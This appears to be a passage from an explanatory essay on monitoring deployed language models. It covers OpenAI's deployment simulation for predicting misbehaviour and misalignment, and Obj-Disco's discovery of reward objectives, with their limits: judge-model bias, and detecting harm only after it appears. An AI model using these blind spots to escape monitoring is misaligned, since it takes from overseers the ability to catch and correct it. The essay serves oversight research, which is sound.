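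OpenAI has tested another method that could be repeated in this way. Deployment simulation uses real ChatGPT conversations to predict, before release, how a new model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that ordinary test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses that could make a new model misbehave. OpenAI used the method to track 20 categories of undesired behaviour and to look for new kinds of misalignment.

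This reply works better for today's language models than for the AI Byrnes has in mind. Obj-Disco can describe a change only after it has appeared in the model's answers, which may be too late if a single plan could do great harm. Chen and colleagues also list the amount of computing it needs and the biases of judge models among the method's main limitations, and they leave real-time use to future work. A monthly search that no one reviews could repeat the same judge model's mistake each time.

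If the search is run from scratch each time, it might also describe the same habit as "longer answers" in June and "more thorough explanations" in July, and an operator couldn't tell whether the reward had changed or only the wording. The support assistant's operators could avoid this by starting every search with their three named features and using the same judge. Obj-Disco adds objectives one at a time to explain what the existing list doesn't, so it could look for a fourth feature while the scores of the first three stayed comparable from month to month.
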